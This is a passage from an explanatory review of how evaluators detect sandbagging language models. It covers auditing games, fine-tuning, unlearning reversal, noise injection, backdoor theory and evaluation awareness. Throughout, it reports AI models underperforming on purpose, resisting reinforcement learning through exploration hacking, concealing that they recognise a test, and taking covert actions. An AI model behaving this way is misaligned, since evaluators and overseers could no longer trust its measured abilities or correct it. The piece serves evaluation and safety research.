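The training has to match the test closely. Training on a science question raised Cedar's score on the hacking exercises by 17 points, but training on other tests didn't raise the score of Oak, which hid only its hacking ability. The blue team took the lack of improvement as a sign that Oak wasn't hiding abilities and lowered its estimate from 93% to 49%, so more access made its answer worse. Training models to stop refusing harmful requests had recovered hidden abilities in some earlier studies, but it didn't help with either Cedar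 or Oak.

This seriously limits evaluators of dangerous capabilities. They can easily write an example answer to a science question, but they may be unable to write one for a months-long research project and may not want to write one for a biological weapon. Taylor and colleagues add that reasoning models often develop a distinctive way of thinking, which training on another model's answers could disrupt.

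Reinforcement learning avoids the need for examples, but a model could defeat it by never producing the successes that the evaluator wants to reward. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to do this. The models resisted reinforcement learning on biosecurity and AI research tasks while still doing well on related ones. The researchers also found that current frontier models can reason explicitly about holding back if they know enough about how they are being trained. The researchers had to train models to resist successfully, so the result isn't evidence that ordinary models resist, but a developer could train a model to do the same.

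Both sandbagging models in the final game also came from the same original model, Llama-3.3-70B. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models with goals of their own. In a small experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues found that models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards, though all eventually unlocked. They did not model a developer who deliberately makes its model resistant to fine-tuning.

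### Modifying the weights or activations

Fine-tuning is one form of model tampering, in which the evaluator changes a model's weights or activations instead of searching for the right prompt. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested tampering against unlearning, which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B, then tried to recover its knowledge of hazardous biology with five kinds of prompt-based attack and six kinds of tampering.

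The original model scored 70% on the biology test. After unlearning, the best version from each of eight methods scored between 24% and 32%, about what guessing would give. Prompts raised these scores to 39% at most, while tampering brought seven of the eight versions back to between 57% and 71%. Che and colleagues report that 16 steps of fine-tuning were enough to undo state-of-the-art unlearning.

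The eighth model reached only 36%, but unlearning had damaged it so badly that it had trouble producing fluent text. It scored 1.2 out of 10 on a test of conversation, compared with 7.8 for the original, so a developer could hardly pass off such a model as its product.

An evaluator who had only asked questions would have concluded that all eight models knew little hazardous biology. Honest developers may make the same mistake and release a model believing that unlearning has worked. The adversarial fine-tuning used biology papers, so the models could have learned some of the material from them. But sixteen steps is very little training for learning a subject, so most of the gain probably came from recovering knowledge the models already had.

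Che and colleagues found that tampering with a model by fine-tuning it usually recovered more capability than the best prompts did. An evaluator can therefore use the result as a cautious estimate of what users might extract with prompts not yet invented. Like training on one example, this method estimates the risk but doesn't show whether anyone hid anything.

Fine-tuning requires access to the weights or a suitable interface, and changing activations requires deeper access. *TamperBench* (2026) has since brought together many such attacks and defences with standard measures, which should make results from different evaluators easier to compare.

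### Adding noise

Tice and colleagues proposed a simpler form of tampering that needs no example answers. The evaluator adds small random numbers to the model's weights and runs the test again. This noise should lower an honest model's score, but it may raise a sandbagging model's score by disrupting whatever causes the underperformance before it does much harm to the underlying ability.

They measured the effect as

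$$\phi=\frac{m}{b},$$

where *b* is the model's score without noise and *m* is its best score at any noise level. If a model scores 40% at first and 60% at some level, the ratio is 1.5. They repeated each test at 100 noise levels in five separate trials and took the largest ratio.

The best of 500 scores is partly luck, so even honest models should have a ratio slightly above 1. The researchers measured ratios of 1.00 to 1.14 for honest models and 1.18 to 10.3 for sandbagging models. Mistral Large, which had underperformed without being told to, had a ratio of about 1.5, compared with 1.08 when the note gave it no reason to fail. A classifier using only the ratio correctly labelled 96.2% of cases, including models it hadn't seen in training.

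Most of these models had been instructed to answer badly, and that behavior may be easy to disrupt. Phi-3-medium had the highest ratio. Since no score can exceed 100%, it must have started below 10%, well under the 25% expected from guessing among four options. It was either avoiding the right answers or failing to answer in the required form, and an evaluator would have noticed either problem without adding noise.

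Adding noise worked much less well on the models from the auditing games. Taylor and colleagues tried a version of the method after the game and found an average ratio of 1.09 on tasks where a model was hiding its ability and 1.04 where it wasn't. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.018), but the two ranges overlap heavily. A cutoff that cleared every honest model in the earlier study would have missed the average sandbagging result here. Cedar reached 1.25 on two tests, but its score often rose with noise even after the password had unlocked its hidden ability.

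The method also needs many runs. A full set of 500 attempts at the AI Security Institute's simulated corporate network could use 50 billion tokens.

Tice and colleagues call the access that noise injection needs "grey-box", meaning permission to change the weights without seeing them, which differs from the term's usual meaning. A developer could offer this access by adding the noise on its own servers. The evaluator would then have to trust the developer to add it, since a dishonest one could return slightly worse answers from the unaltered model.

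### What no test can find

Cryptographers have proved that some hidden behaviour is beyond any practical test. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, studied classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories, such as loan applications to approve or refuse. A backdoor lets anyone with a secret key change the model's answer to any input by altering that input slightly. Their theorem has a black-box part and a white-box part:

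- **With black-box access**, and assuming that secure digital signatures exist, a dishonest developer can put a backdoor into any classifier. No efficient algorithm that only asks questions can find even one input on which the altered classifier and the original differ.
- **With white-box access**, the result covers only certain simple models, namely those that learn from random features and networks with a single hidden layer. For these, no efficient algorithm can tell a clean model from an altered one even with all the weights and the training data. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard, in one case problems about lattices and in the other a problem about finding hidden structure in random networks.

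"Efficient" means that the computing time doesn't grow explosively with the size of the model. The theorem rules out a test that finds every backdoor by asking the model questions, however the evaluator chooses them. It also rules out a white-box test that works for every kind of model, because such a test would have to work for the simple models too.

It doesn't show that large language models can contain backdoors that someone with the weights can't detect, or that any developer has planted one. It also doesn't rule out catching a developer who is careless or whose training records reveal the backdoor.

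A model that hides its biology skills until it receives a secret phrase resembles a backdoored model, though sandbagging and backdooring aren't quite the same problem. An evaluator can't expect to find the phrase by searching because, as Che and colleagues note, there are vastly more possible 20-token prompts than particles in the known universe.

Removing a backdoor may still work, because it is an easier goal than detecting one. An evaluator only needs a procedure that gives an acceptable model whether or not the original was altered, so she never has to tell an altered model from a clean one. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there were none.

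They illustrate the idea with a program that adds numbers correctly except on a random 15% of inputs. To check 17 + 25, a user can pick a random number, say 10, and ask for 17 + 10, then 25 − 10, and then the sum of the two answers. The program no longer receives the original question, so an error planted there has no effect. All three steps are right about 61% of the time. The user can make an error very unlikely by repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the most common answer, even without knowing which inputs the program gets wrong.

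Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2024 that similar procedures can remove backdoors from machine learning models using only black-box access. But the proofs require the correct answers to follow a fairly simple mathematical rule, such as a nearly linear one. Addition follows such a rule, but nobody knows of one for questions about virology or hacking.

For language models, the case for removal therefore depends on experiments such as the auditing games. Further training isn't guaranteed to work even in theory, because the 2022 paper showed that some backdoors survive it. An evaluator who trains a model and sees no improvement has evidence, but not proof, that the model lacks the ability. The evidence is stronger if she trained it on good examples of the same task.

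### Evaluation awareness and the case for deeper access

A model that sandbags unprompted must at least suspect that it is being tested. *Evaluation Faking* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that models behave more safely when they recognise a test, and that reasoning models recognise one more often than others. O'Brien reports figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but mentioned its suspicion in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

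Reading a model's written reasoning seems to miss much of its awareness. Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview found awareness in the written reasoning 0.8% of the time and in the model's internals 6.5% of the time. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026) cites these results and builds its argument on the gap between them.

Knowing that it is being tested can also change how a model behaves. Apollo and OpenAI edited o3's reasoning to remove remarks about being tested, and the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such remarks in other cases, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. This experiment requires editing the reasoning before the model continues, which evaluators can't do through an ordinary interface. It measured o3's behaviour rather than its ability, and a model that knows it is being tested may still do its best unless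 it has some reason to fail.

Apollo wants evaluators to have access to a model's raw reasoning and internal activations, to versions with fewer safeguards, and to fine-tuning. Apollo says that if a developer can suppress a model's awareness of being tested in the developer's own evaluations, outside evaluators should be able to do the same.

The main argument against deeper access is that it makes leaks and theft more likely. Apollo replies that developers can give deeper access and still protect trade secrets, for example by using isolated testing environments. But it acknowledges that developers need to build the infrastructure and researchers still have to work out the details, so the objection is not yet fully answered.

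The objection has more force against some methods than others:

| Method | What the evaluator must be able to do | Main security risk |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts and trying prompts | Ask questions and set the system prompt | Little beyond ordinary use |
| Reading the model's reasoning | See it unedited | Competitors could train their own models on it |
| Probes and sparse autoencoders | Record activations | Activations reveal more about the model than its answers do |
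| Training on examples | Fine-tune the model | The result may be a more dangerous model |
| Adding noise | Have someone change the weights | Little, if the developer adds the noise |

Fine-tuning is the most effective method in the table, and an evaluator can do it through an interface without holding the weights. The developer can keep the fine-tuned model on its own servers and delete it after the test. Fear of theft is therefore a good reason to refuse evaluators a copy of the weights, but it doesn't justify refusing all fine-tuning.

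With access through an interface, however, the evaluator has to send the developer an example from the real test together with the correct answer. She also can't see whether the server trained the model she was testing, or did any training at all. She could include a harmless made-up fact among the examples and ask the model about it afterwards. A correct answer would show that some training had taken place, but a developer determined to cheat could teach the model only that fact.
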